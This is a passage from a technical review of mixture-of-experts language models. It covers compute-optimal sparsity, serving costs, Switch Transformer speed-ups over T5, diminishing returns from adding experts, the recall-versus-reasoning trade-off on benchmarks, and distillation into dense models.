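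One of their searches assumed a training budget of 256 GPUs for 20 days. At peak speed, these GPUs could perform 9.95 × 10²³ FLOPs. The winning design runs at 12.4% of peak, so it performs 1.23 × 10²³ FLOPs, enough to train 14.5 billion active parameters on 1.42 trillion tokens. This design has 96 experts per layer, sends each token to two of them, and has an activation rate of 4.4%, as in the middle row of the table. Another design would have completed over 50% more useful FLOPs in the same 20 days but reached a higher loss, because it had too few total parameters.

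When the researchers counted only FLOPs, the best activation rate was always the lowest the data covered, about 1.5%. When they included the cluster's limits, the best rate stayed between 3.7% and 8.5% for training times of 10 to 40 days on 128 to 1,024 GPUs, with no steady trend as the budget changed. With 32 GPUs running for five days, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the one chosen by FLOPs alone.

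The evidence for the exact optimum is weaker than the evidence that such limits matter. The 20-day search uses about 150 times the compute of the largest training run used to fit the scaling law. Changes in most of the fitted constants can also offset each other, so the individual terms in the table are less certain than their sum.

The researchers then trained four of the designs on 64 GPUs. The order of their speeds matched the prediction, but the penalty for extreme designs was smaller:

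| Total parameters | Activation rate | Granularity | Predicted relative speed | Measured relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 3.4% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 4.4% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66 billion | 12.8% | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 66 billion | 11.1% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Speed here means the share of peak FLOPs that a run turned into useful work, relative to the fastest run. If the estimates generally exaggerate the hardware time that very sparse models need, the true optimum lies at a lower activation rate than the search found. The two models with the lowest activation rates also had the lowest losses. The 126-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss for much of training when the researchers plotted loss against FLOPs, and the 250-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss toward the end when they plotted it against hardware time. That reversal supports counting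 hardware time, but it favored the larger, sparser model, and the margins were close to the noise in the curves.

Better software would probably also move the optimum toward sparser models. The Amazon team used a fairly basic configuration of NVIDIA's training library and left out several of its newer features. Their winning design would sustain about 280 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, while NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200 systems with the full set of optimizations. The comparison is rough because the machines differ and NVIDIA's software supports faster 8-bit arithmetic.

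### The cost of serving a finished model

Serving a model, which means running it to answer users' requests, doesn't require the gradients or optimizer data used in training. It still requires every expert to be available, because any token may go to any of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) points out that all experts therefore sit in the GPU's fast memory, so serving requires memory for the total parameters, which FLOPs do not measure.

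The cost depends heavily on batch size, the number of tokens a system processes together. A GPU has to read weights from memory before it can use them, and it spreads the cost of each read over all the tokens that need those weights. In a dense layer every token uses the same weights. With E experts and k per token, a batch of B tokens gives each expert only

B × k / E

tokens on average. Take a Switch-Base layer with weights stored at one byte each and a batch of 256 tokens. The dense layer reads 4.7 MB, or 18 KB per token. The expert layer gives each of its 128 experts two tokens and reads 604 MB, or 2.4 MB per token. A larger batch lowers both figures, and with enough tokens per expert, arithmetic takes longer than reading weights.

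Long texts make large batches difficult. For every text in progress, the system keeps a cache of attention data that grows with the text's length and takes up fast memory that the experts also need. *The qs Inequality*, by the AMD researchers Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), compares several large models, each with a hypothetical dense model of equal quality that is assumed to need five times as many active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses 8 of 256 experts, the dense model would be 5/32, or 16%, of its total size. In a batch large enough to use every expert, DeepSeek-V3 would therefore read about 6.4 times as much feed-forward weight data per token as the dense model.

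Their calculated speeds for 64 GPUs favor the dense rival at all ordinary text lengths:

| Text length (tokens) | Batch, DeepSeek-V3 | Batch, dense rival | Speed advantage of dense rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1× |
| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3× |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5× |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3× |

For texts of 1,000 tokens, the batches are so large that reading weights hardly matters. The sparse model does a tenth of the dense model's arithmetic, but moving tokens between GPUs takes 17 times as long as that arithmetic. At 128,000 tokens, memory traffic accounts for most of the gap. The two models' batches are nearly the same size, so the lost cache space matters much less than the division of each batch among the experts. With extremely long texts, only a few tokens are in progress at once, so most experts stay idle and the sparse model no longer has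 to read all its weights.

These are calculations, and the assumed factor of five is their weakest part. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena derived it from two pairs of small models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion active parameters, by inverting Kaplan's power law. The law's exponent is so small that a 1% error in a loss changes the implied size by about 14%. If a dense model needed 32 times DeepSeek-V3's active parameters to match it, the two would be the same size, and the difference in weight traffic would disappear. A smaller factor would favor the dense model even more. For Grok-1, which uses two of only eight experts, lowering the factor from five to two raised the dense model's advantage at 128,000 tokens from 1.6 to 2.3 times.

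They also concluded that Switch-C could not handle even one text of 128,000 tokens on 64 GPUs. This seems inconsistent with the model's size. At the one byte per weight they assumed, its parameters take 1.57 TB, while 64 GPUs with 180 GB each have 11.5 TB of memory. The result probably depends on how their calculation divides the weights among the GPUs.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest training a sparse model and then distilling it into a smaller dense model trained to imitate its predictions. Fedus and colleagues had tried this with a 3.8-billion-parameter Switch-Base as the teacher and a dense model the size of T5-Base as the student. The student's loss was 1.580, compared with 1.636 for an ordinary T5-Base and 1.444 for the teacher. Distillation removed the extra resources needed for serving but kept only 29% of the teacher's improvement over T5-Base.

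## How much faster did the original models learn?

Fedus and colleagues compared the Switch models with T5, a family of dense Google models that includes T5-Base. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) had trained T5 to fill gaps in text in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, and the Switch models learned the same task. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a passage and leaves a marker in each gap. If "leaves the" is hidden in "the ferry leaves the harbor at noon", the encoder reads the rest and the decoder has to write the missing words. The loss counts only those words. Filling a gap is easier than predicting the next word because there is context on both sides, so these losses are not comparable with those of left-to-right models such as Chinchilla.

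The training text came from C4, about 750 GB of English web pages that Raffel's team had filtered from a public crawl. Fedus's team used a revised version without text repeated inside a single example. In their main runs, each training step covered about 1 million tokens.

Most of the comparisons are FLOP-matched, meaning both models use the same compute per token. Switch-Base has the same width and depth as T5-Base, and Switch-Large matches T5-Large in the same way. In the scaling tests, every model trained for the same number of steps, and therefore on the same amount of text. In the timed runs, every model trained on 32 Google TPUv3 cores.

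### Speed-ups over T5-Base and T5-Large

The 64-expert Switch-Base took 60,000 steps to reach the loss that T5-Base reached in 450,000, or 7.5 times fewer. Fedus and colleagues also reported that it reached this loss in one-seventh of the time, the basis for their headline claim of up to sevenfold faster training.

The figure for time looks slightly high, because a Switch step takes longer than a T5 step. If the 64-expert model were as slow as the 128-expert one, which takes 1.6 times as long per example as T5-Base, 7.5 times fewer steps would save a factor of only 4.7 in time. It may be faster, since a 32-expert model reached 1,390 examples per second in another test by Fedus's team. At that speed, the factor would be 6.5. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) later gave the time saving over T5 models as four- to sevenfold. *Taming Sparsely Activated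 Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) reports that Switch-Base runs at only about half the speed of T5-Base, but its figure of 780 examples per second matches the speed of a widened Switch-Base that does more work per token.

In a side experiment, Fedus and colleagues put experts into the attention step as well as the feed-forward step, with 32 experts in each layer. After 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.513, compared with 1.548 for feed-forward experts alone. Most of that advantage disappeared when the models were compared after 16 hours of training, with losses of 1.607 and 1.614, because the extra routing cut training speed from 1,480 to 1,240 examples per second. Attention experts also made training diverge in the 16-bit format, so the final design left them out.

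T5-Base is also not the only dense model worth beating. Anyone with more compute to spend could train a larger dense model instead, such as T5-Large, which has 739 million parameters and spends about 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token. Fedus's team reported that Switch-Base still reached a given loss 2.5 times faster than T5-Large. In their most detailed timings, of the 128-expert model, the advantage was somewhat smaller:

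| Model | Total parameters | Loss after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to reach a loss of 1.495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 223 million | 1.731 | 1,600 | not reached |
| T5-Large | 739 million | 1.550 | 470 | 131.1 |
| Switch-Base, 128 experts | 7.4 billion | 1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |

Switch-Base reached the threshold 2.1 times as fast as T5-Large. Multiplying training time by processing speed gives the number of examples each model needed, about 222 million for T5-Large and 226 million for Switch-Base. Switch-Base therefore learned about as much from each example as T5-Large did, and finished sooner because it processed examples about twice as fast.

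Switch-Base has 33 times the parameters of T5-Base, and after 100,000 steps its loss was about the same as that of a dense model with 3.3 times the parameters of T5-Base. By this rough comparison, inactive parameters can substitute for compute, but it takes many of them to match one active parameter.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the comparison on a mixture of 101 languages, using a multilingual version of T5-Base as the dense model. After 1 million steps, the sparse model had a lower loss in every language. On average it needed five times fewer steps to reach the dense model's final loss, and the speed-up was at least fourfold in 91% of the languages. The speed-up is measured in steps, so the savings in time would be smaller. The results are not 101 independent tests, because a single pair of models learned all the languages together, but they make it unlikely that the gain depends on some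 peculiarity of English web text.

### Diminishing returns from more experts

The published losses for the FLOP-matched models cover 16 to 256 experts. T5-Base corresponds to one expert per layer, and going from one to 16 takes four doublings, so the last column divides the first gain by four.

| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Loss | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling of experts |
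|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (T5-Base) | 223 million | 1.636 | – | – |
| 16 | 1.1 billion | 1.505 | 0.131 | 0.033 |
| 32 | 2.0 billion | 1.474 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 3.8 billion | 1.444 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 128 | 7.4 billion | 1.432 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 14.7 billion | 1.427 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Each doubling of the number of experts lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats up to 64 experts, and then the gains shrink quickly. The first 16 experts account for 63% of the total improvement. The last doubling adds 7.3 billion parameters, half the final model, and lowers the loss by 0.005 nats, part of which could be due to chance. The 2022 review says the slowdown starts at 256 experts, but in these figures it starts at 128.

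Each of the last two doublings of the number of experts gave 0.4 times the gain of the one before. If that pattern continued, all further doublings together would lower the loss by less than 0.004 nats. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that adding experts alone would do little to improve this model. One likely reason is that each expert processes less text as the number of experts grows. If a batch of 1 million tokens is split evenly, each of 16 experts gets about 65,000 tokens, and each of 256 gets about 4,000.

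Clark and colleagues found similar flattening in an independent and much larger study at DeepMind. They trained 168 models in six sizes, some dense and the others with 2 to 512 experts per layer, all on 130 billion tokens. Their models predicted text from left to right. A plain power law in the number of experts, E, did not fit the results well at the extremes, so they replaced E with a quantity that levels off:

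1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + c) + 1/E_max

For their best routing method, E_max is about 314 and c is about 1.86. The formula gives an effective expert count, Ê, of 54 for 64 experts, 91 for 128, 141 for 256 and 195 for 512. Ê never exceeds 314, however many experts a layer has.

According to the fit by Clark's team, going from 128 to 256 experts in a model with 223 million active parameters would reduce the loss by about 1.4%, while the Switch figures show a reduction of 0.35%. Returns diminish in both studies, but how early and how sharply depends on the set-up. Clark's team recommended 64 or 128 experts and noted that larger numbers still help a little.

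According to the 2022 review by Fedus and colleagues, the largest of the recurrent models that Shazeer's team built in 2017, with 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, generalized worse than smaller versions.

A designer who wants a much lower loss therefore has to add compute per token as well as experts. Fedus and colleagues drew the same conclusion and made the experts larger in one of their two biggest models. Zoph and colleagues went further a year later. Their largest model has 269 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as Switch-C, but uses about as much compute as a dense model with 32 billion.

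### The largest models

Fedus's team compared its two largest models with T5-XXL. Switch-XXL, with 64 experts per routed layer, matches T5-XXL's compute per token, while Switch-C uses about one-seventh as much.

| Model | Total parameters | FLOPs per sequence | Loss at step 250,000 | Loss at step 500,000 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.147 | 1.095 | 0.052 |
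| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.086 | 1.008 | 0.078 |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 0.89 trillion | 1.096 | 1.043 | 0.053 |

Both sparse models had a lower loss than T5-XXL at both points. Switch-C's result is more striking because it used far less compute per token. Switch-XXL, with fewer parameters but more compute than Switch-C, had the lowest loss of the three, which fits the diminishing returns at smaller sizes.

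At step 250,000, Switch-XXL led T5-XXL by over 0.061 nats and Switch-C led it by 0.051, though Fedus and colleagues wrote that both leads were over 0.061. They also wrote that the gap grows as training continues. Switch-XXL's lead grew to 0.087 at step 500,000, but Switch-C's stayed almost the same, at 0.052.

Switch Transformers describes these gaps as lower bounds because T5-XXL trained on an older version of C4 than the Switch models did, and the repeated passages in that version are easy to copy.

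### Why a small loss gap becomes a large speed-up

At step 250,000, Switch-C's loss was only 0.051 nats (4%) lower than T5-XXL's, a difference that raises the typical probability of the correct token from 0.318 to 0.334. But T5-XXL was improving so slowly by then that it needed another 250,000 steps to lower its loss by 0.052 nats. Switch-C's speed-up was therefore a factor of two, since its loss at step 250,000 almost exactly matched T5-XXL's at step 500,000.

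A simple rule converts one into the other. If the baseline's loss falls by s with each doubling of its training, a loss gap of g corresponds to a speed-up in steps of about

2^(g/s)

With s = 0.052, and assuming T5-XXL would have kept improving at the same rate, Switch-XXL's gap of 0.061 at step 250,000 corresponds to a speed-up of about 2.3, and its gap of 0.087 at step 500,000 to about 3.2. A given gap corresponds to a larger speed-up when the baseline's curve is flatter. If T5-XXL had improved by only 0.026 per doubling, a gap of 0.051 would correspond to a speed-up of 3.9. A large speed-up over a dense model late in its training can therefore reflect a modest difference in quality.

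The best-known claim about the largest models is that Switch-C reached a fixed loss four times faster than T5-XXL with the same compute budget. Fedus and colleagues did not show how they arrived at this number. The losses support a factor of two in steps, so each step would also have to take half as long. That is plausible, since Switch-C does about one-seventh as much arithmetic per sequence as T5-XXL, but it would imply that much of the theoretical saving was lost to overhead.

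Measurements of the actual training runs complicate the picture. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recorded the resources behind several Google models:

| Model | Chips | Days | Total FLOPs | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 512 | 20 | 4.05 × 10²² | 86 |
| Switch, 1.5 trillion parameters | 1,024 | 27 | 8.22 × 10²² | 179 |

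The trillion-parameter Switch run took 2.7 times as much chip time as the T5 run and twice as many FLOPs. Patterson and colleagues did not give the number of steps in the Switch run, so these totals do not contradict a fourfold speed-up in reaching a fixed loss.

Switch-C's FLOP total is also higher than expected from its design. T5-XXL uses 6.3 trillion FLOPs per sequence in the forward pass. Tripling that to include the backward pass, then multiplying by 2,048 sequences per step and 1 million steps, gives 3.9 × 10²², close to the measured total. The same calculation for Switch-C gives 5.5 × 10²¹, a fifteenth of what Patterson's team measured.

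A longer run, larger batches or padding could account for the difference. A batch of 1 million tokens spread over 2,048 cores puts 512 tokens on each core, or an average of a quarter of a token for each of the 2,048 experts. Each expert needs at least one whole slot per core, so with batches of that size the experts would process at least four slots for every real token.

### How fair was the comparison?

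Matching FLOPs isolates the effect of the extra parameters but leaves total size unmatched. The 64-expert Switch-Base has 17 times as many parameters as T5-Base, and the speed tests included no dense model of the same total size as Switch-Base, though Raffel's team had already trained a T5 with 2.8 billion parameters.

The difference in memory during training is much smaller than 17-fold. With data parallelism on 32 cores, T5-Base keeps 32 identical copies of its 223 million weights. If Switch-Base's 64 experts are spread evenly, each core holds two experts from each of the 12 routed layers plus a copy of everything else, about 280 million weights in total, so Switch-Base needs only about a quarter more weight memory per core. Most of its additional parameters replace duplicates, an advantage on a cluster that disappears on a single chip.

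Comparing models after an equal number of steps raises a different problem, because a small dense model can by then have trained far longer than is a sensible use of compute. At about 1 million tokens per step, T5-Base had seen 472 billion tokens by step 450,000. That is about 2,100 tokens per parameter, or about 320 counting only the hidden tokens it had to predict. According to the corrected Chinchilla result, the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter.

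Raffel and colleagues had already compared ways to use four times the compute. A model the size of T5-Base trained for four times as many steps scored 74.7 on the SuperGLUE tests, while a model four times larger trained for the original number of steps scored 78.0. The two approaches did almost equally well on a few other tasks, but training a small model for longer often worked less well. T5-Base at step 450,000 is therefore an easy baseline to beat. The 2.1- to 2.5-fold speed-up over T5-Large is a better estimate of the advantage over a well-chosen dense model than the sevenfold speed-up over T5-Base.

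The Chinchilla formula, with its refitted constants, gives a rough idea of why the gains over T5-Base were so large. These constants come from models that predict text from left to right, so they are only approximate here. For a dense model with 223 million parameters and 472 billion tokens, the size term is about 0.60 nats and the data term about 0.11. More parameters would therefore help such a model much more than additional text would, which favors adding experts. For T5-XXL at step 500,000, the terms are much closer, at about 0.16 and 0.11, and the speed-ups over it were only two- to threefold in steps.

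## Did the lower loss make the models better at tasks?

Filling gaps in web text is only a stand-in for useful skills, so Fedus and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base, T5-Large and their FLOP-matched Switch counterparts on eleven language tasks. All four models had first trained on 576 billion tokens. During fine-tuning, they checked each model's score every 200 steps for 16,000 steps and reported the best one. Picking the best of 80 scores makes every result a little too high, but it treats the four models alike.

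### Scores after fine-tuning

The last three tasks in the table are closed-book, which means the model has to answer questions from memory, without any text to consult.

| Task | What the model does | T5-Base | Switch-Base | T5-Large | Switch-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Mixed language understanding | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language understanding | 75.1 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
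| SQuAD | Finds an answer in a given passage | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Winogrande | Works out what a sentence refers to | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| ANLI | Judges whether a statement follows from a text | 51.8 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| XSum | Summarizes a news article | 18.7 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| ARC Easy | Answers science questions | 56.7 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| ARC Challenge | Answers harder science questions | 35.5 | 32.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
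| Web Questions | Recalls facts | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 31.3 |
| Natural Questions | Recalls facts | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| TriviaQA | Recalls facts | 24.5 | 30.7 | 29.5 | 36.9 |

At equal compute per token, the extra parameters helped. Switch-Base beat T5-Base on ten tasks, and Switch-Large beat T5-Large on nine. The exceptions were the ARC science questions, where the results were mixed. ARC Challenge may be a poor measure here, since T5-Large also scored no better than T5-Base. The gain on TriviaQA was large at both sizes, 6.2 points for Base and 7.4 for Large, while the gain on SuperGLUE shrank from 4.4 points for Base to 2.0 for Large.

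Switch-Base looks weaker next to T5-Large. At step 500,000 of pre-training it had the lower loss, 1.306 against 1.350, yet T5-Large scored higher on ten of the eleven tasks, by 3.2 points on SuperGLUE and 5.8 on Winogrande. Switch-Base scored higher only on TriviaQA. It has ten times as many parameters as T5-Large but does less than a third as much computation per token. Its 2.1- to 2.5-fold speed advantage over T5-Large is therefore in reaching a given loss, which did not lead to equal task scores.

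### The largest models

Switch-XXL showed the same split between recall and other skills. Fedus and colleagues tested a version trained on 503 billion tokens, about half as much text as T5-XXL. It beat T5-XXL on all three closed-book tasks, with 47.5 against 42.9 on TriviaQA, but scored lower on SuperGLUE, with 87.5 against 89.3. The shorter training may explain the lower SuperGLUE score, but probably not all of it, because Switch-XXL's lead of 0.087 nats in loss was more than T5-XXL was likely to make up in the second half of its training.

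Fedus and colleagues also noted as an anomaly that Switch-C scored 87.7 on SQuAD and Switch-XXL scored 89.6, although they described the two models' losses as similar. Switch-C has more parameters than Switch-XXL but uses far less compute per token. SQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so remembering more facts should not help much.

This pair alone is weak evidence. Switch-C's loss was 0.035 nats higher, about two thirds of the drop in T5-XXL's loss from doubling its training. Switch-C also scored slightly below T5-Large, which does about half as much computation per token, so compute cannot be the whole explanation either.

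The team then plotted pre-training loss against task scores for all its models. Small and medium dense and sparse models with the same loss did about equally well on SuperGLUE, but among the largest models, the dense ones often did better. On TriviaQA, sparse models seemed to do better than dense ones with the same loss. Fedus and colleagues cautioned that they had too few runs to confirm either pattern.

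These results suggest a hypothesis: stored parameters help a model recall facts, and compute per token helps it reason.

### Why recall and reasoning might need different resources

A model must store an arbitrary fact to recall it, because it cannot work the fact out from others. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year in which an institution was founded. If the year is between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and storing the answer takes about 9 bits. Earlier research estimated that language models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one founding year takes up at least two to five parameters. Adding experts gives a model more parameters for storing such facts without increasing the compute per token.

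Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, turned the argument into mathematics. Suppose a network must memorize an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, so a dense network needs roughly n parameters to be able to represent any of them, and it uses them all every time. A network with K experts can give each expert n/K of the sequences. The parameters it uses per sequence are then roughly

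n/K + K·m

where m is the length of a token's vector and K·m is the size of the router. With a million sequences, 100 experts and vectors of 100 numbers, that is 20,000 active parameters instead of a million. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.) The total is about the same for the two networks.

In their reasoning example, a model must decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Attention has to pack the relevant information about the whole graph into one vector before an expert processes it. If the vector is too short, no number of experts can recover the missing information. A dense model with the same total size as a model with K experts can have vectors about √K times longer, or eight times longer for K = 64, so it can solve problems that the sparse model cannot.

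This proof covers only one-layer networks, and its result depends on vector length, not compute. A Switch model's vectors are as long as those of its FLOP-matched dense counterpart, so for that comparison the theorem implies that experts would not help with such problems, but not that they would do harm.

Experiments on artificial tasks agreed with the theory. Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models to memorize phone books with up to 3 million invented names and numbers. The size of the largest book that a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a 50-point graph, extra experts helped little and accuracy depended on active parameters instead. In these models, active parameters rose only when the vectors got longer,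 so the experiment cannot separate the effect of compute from that of vector length.

The researchers also trained 20-layer language models on about 63 billion tokens each. Scores on five tests of world knowledge again depended on total parameters. On commonsense and math tests, sparse models did worse than dense models with the same total size. Among models with equal loss, the sparse ones scored higher on world knowledge and about the same on reasoning. These results support the part of the hypothesis about recall, but they do not reproduce the disadvantage that Fedus's team saw on SuperGLUE in its largest models.

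### Equal loss, unequal reasoning

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of the reasoning half in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained families of 16-layer models in three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts per token. Every model in the main experiment saw the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. To test memorization, they used TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. To test reasoning, they used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and a variant, GSM-Plus.

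Adding experts always lowered the training loss. Accuracy on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose as the loss fell. On GSM8K, accuracy rose up to a certain number of experts and then fell, even though the loss kept improving. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more experts per token scored higher on reasoning. The results for Switch-C and Switch-XXL had already suggested this pattern.

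The best number of experts depended on how much compute the model used per token. More experts helped on every task in models with few active parameters, but math scores were better with fewer total experts in models with many active parameters.

Nakamura and colleagues attributed this to compute per token and data per parameter. They argued that reasoning needs a lot of training data for each stored parameter, and that a fixed amount of text provides too little when a model has many experts. Math accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. At the same ratio, models with more experts per token still did better, so data per parameter is not the whole explanation.

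In the study, TriviaQA errors followed the training loss almost regardless of how sparse the model was, whereas Jelassi and colleagues had earlier found that sparse models recalled more facts at equal loss. Extra parameters helped recall in both studies, but in Nakamura's models the benefit seems to come entirely through the lower loss. The studies also classify HellaSwag differently, the newer one as memorization and the older one as commonsense reasoning.

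The decline in math scores survived several checks:

- Sampling 128 answers to each problem and taking the most common one raised scores but left the decline in place.
- So did further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.
- Removing GSM8K problems and their synthetic copies from the training text did not change the trend before reinforcement learning, though it changed it somewhat afterward.
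- Models trained mainly on Python code showed the same pattern on two programming tests.
- Doubling the number of experts per token only when the finished model was running gave no lasting gain.

The last result suggests that a model has to train with the extra compute to benefit from it. Among models with equal training loss, those trained with lower learning rates reasoned better, so a mismatch between loss and reasoning is not unique to expert layers.

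The main weakness of the study is its fixed amount of text. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledged that with more data, the best design for reasoning might have more experts. They trained one model, with 16 experts per layer, on 1 trillion tokens. Its TriviaQA accuracy rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, but its GSM8K accuracy rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%, probably because most of the added text was general web text. They trained no other models on as much text, so it is unclear whether the best number of experts would change.

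### Newer evidence

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, reported an apparently opposite result. They trained models with 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters at Meta. Expanding the expert layers up to 16-fold consistently improved the average score on 14 benchmarks and also improved the reasoning score, an average of GSM8K and BBH, a set of difficult puzzles. With equal training compute, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least an eightfold expansion beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters on both measures.

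The two studies may be compatible. At the smaller of Meta's two compute budgets, the 0.3-billion model with an eightfold expansion would have trained on about 280 billion tokens, or over 200 per total parameter. The 0.6-billion model would have trained on nearly 50 per parameter. Both ratios are well above 20, the level below which Nakamura's models got worse at math. Nakamura's team also found that experts helped reasoning when models had few active parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore show that experts can improve reasoning in small models with plenty of data, but the decline appeared under different conditions.

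Looping, their main subject, separates compute from storage more directly. A looped model sends each token through the same middle layers several times, which adds compute but no parameters. The table compares a looped model with a larger ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute.

| | Ordinary sparse model | Looped sparse model, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
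| Total parameters | 2.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Compute per token in use | 1 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| BBH | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.2 | 46.7 |

The looped model matched the larger one on reasoning but was far behind on trivia, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the looped model trained on about half as many tokens, which may also have reduced how many facts it stored.

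Evidence for the recall half has grown in 2026. Li put 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, to 93 open models whose sizes are public. Among the sparse models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, while active parameters explained 41%. These models come from many companies and differ in their training data, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it covers models far larger than those in the controlled studies. *MobileMoE* (2026) compared two small sparse models with dense ones and found that the sparse models' largest advantages were in knowledge and reading. In *MoRE* (2026), an expert layer redesigned to store more parameters at the same active FLOPs memorized more phone-book entries than a standard one.

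If facts mainly need storage, a full feed-forward network may be more complex than necessary for holding them. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) proposes splitting a fixed number of parameters between experts and a lookup table that retrieves a stored vector for each short sequence of words. Extra storage also has a drawback. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that sparse models overfit more to repeated text.

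### Moving the gains into a dense model

Distillation would let a developer use experts only in training, but distilling the 3.8-billion-parameter Switch-Base into a dense student transferred just 29% of its gain. Training the student to imitate the teacher's predictions transferred 3%. Also copying the teacher's non-expert weights into the student raised this to 20%, and mixing the teacher's predictions with the correct words raised it to 29%.

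Using a larger teacher hardly improved the student. Increasing the teacher from 1.1 billion to 14.7 billion parameters lowered its loss by 0.078 nats, but lowered the student's by only 0.009. On SuperGLUE, the student kept about 30% of its teacher's gain over T5-Base. T5-Base scored 74.6, the distilled student 76.6 and its 7.4-billion-parameter teacher 81.3.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, tried a more direct conversion. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. In each layer they picked eight experts that were important and different from one another, and joined them into a single dense network. They then trained this 3.3-billion-parameter student to imitate the original on about 4 billion tokens.

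| Model | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Sparse teacher, 30 billion parameters | 79.7% |
| Ordinary dense Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.3% |
| Ordinary dense Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 66.6% |
| Dense student from the sparse teacher, 3.3 billion | 58.1% |
| Dense student from a 32-billion dense teacher, 3.4 billion | 51.8% |

The sparse teacher was better than a dense teacher of similar total size, and it made each training step 1.6 times faster because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. But the student still did much worse than an ordinary dense model half its size. Longer distillation would probably narrow that gap, since 4 billion tokens is very little training. The student fell furthest behind its teacher on MMLU, with 46.1% against 83.2%. If knowledge depends on total parameters, some of that drop is unavoidable, because the student has only a ninth as many parameters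 as its teacher.

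## Is one expert per token the best choice?

Fedus and colleagues sent each token to a single expert, although Shazeer and colleagues had believed that a router needs to choose at least two experts in order to learn. Fedus and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Ramachandran and Le, which found that the lower layers of models with many routed layers needed more than one expert per token. More recently, researchers have asked whether a token should use one large expert or several small ones of the same total size.

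### Why two experts seemed necessary

Shazeer's condition holds because the 2017 router picked experts before applying the softmax. It kept the k highest scores and replaced the others with minus infinity. With k = 1, the softmax then gives the one remaining score a weight of 1, whatever its value. Small changes in the scores don't affect the layer's output, so the language task gives the router no gradient. The Switch router applies the softmax to all the scores before it picks an expert. With the earlier scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the 2017 router would multiply expert 1's output by exactly 1, while Switch multiplies it by 0.60, which changes with the scores.

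The Switch router can therefore learn with one expert, but it learns less from each token than it would with two. Suppose, as before, that the gradient on expert 1's contribution is 0.5, so the loss would fall if expert 1 contributed less. The gradient on expert 2's score is then −0.066, so that score rises even though expert 2 never ran and may be no better. If the layer also runs expert 2, the gradient on its score depends on its output too. If that output raises the loss as much as expert 1's does, the gradient becomes +0.020 and the score falls. If it lowers the loss by the same amount, the gradient is −0.152, and the score rises more than twice as fast as with one expert.

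### The original comparison

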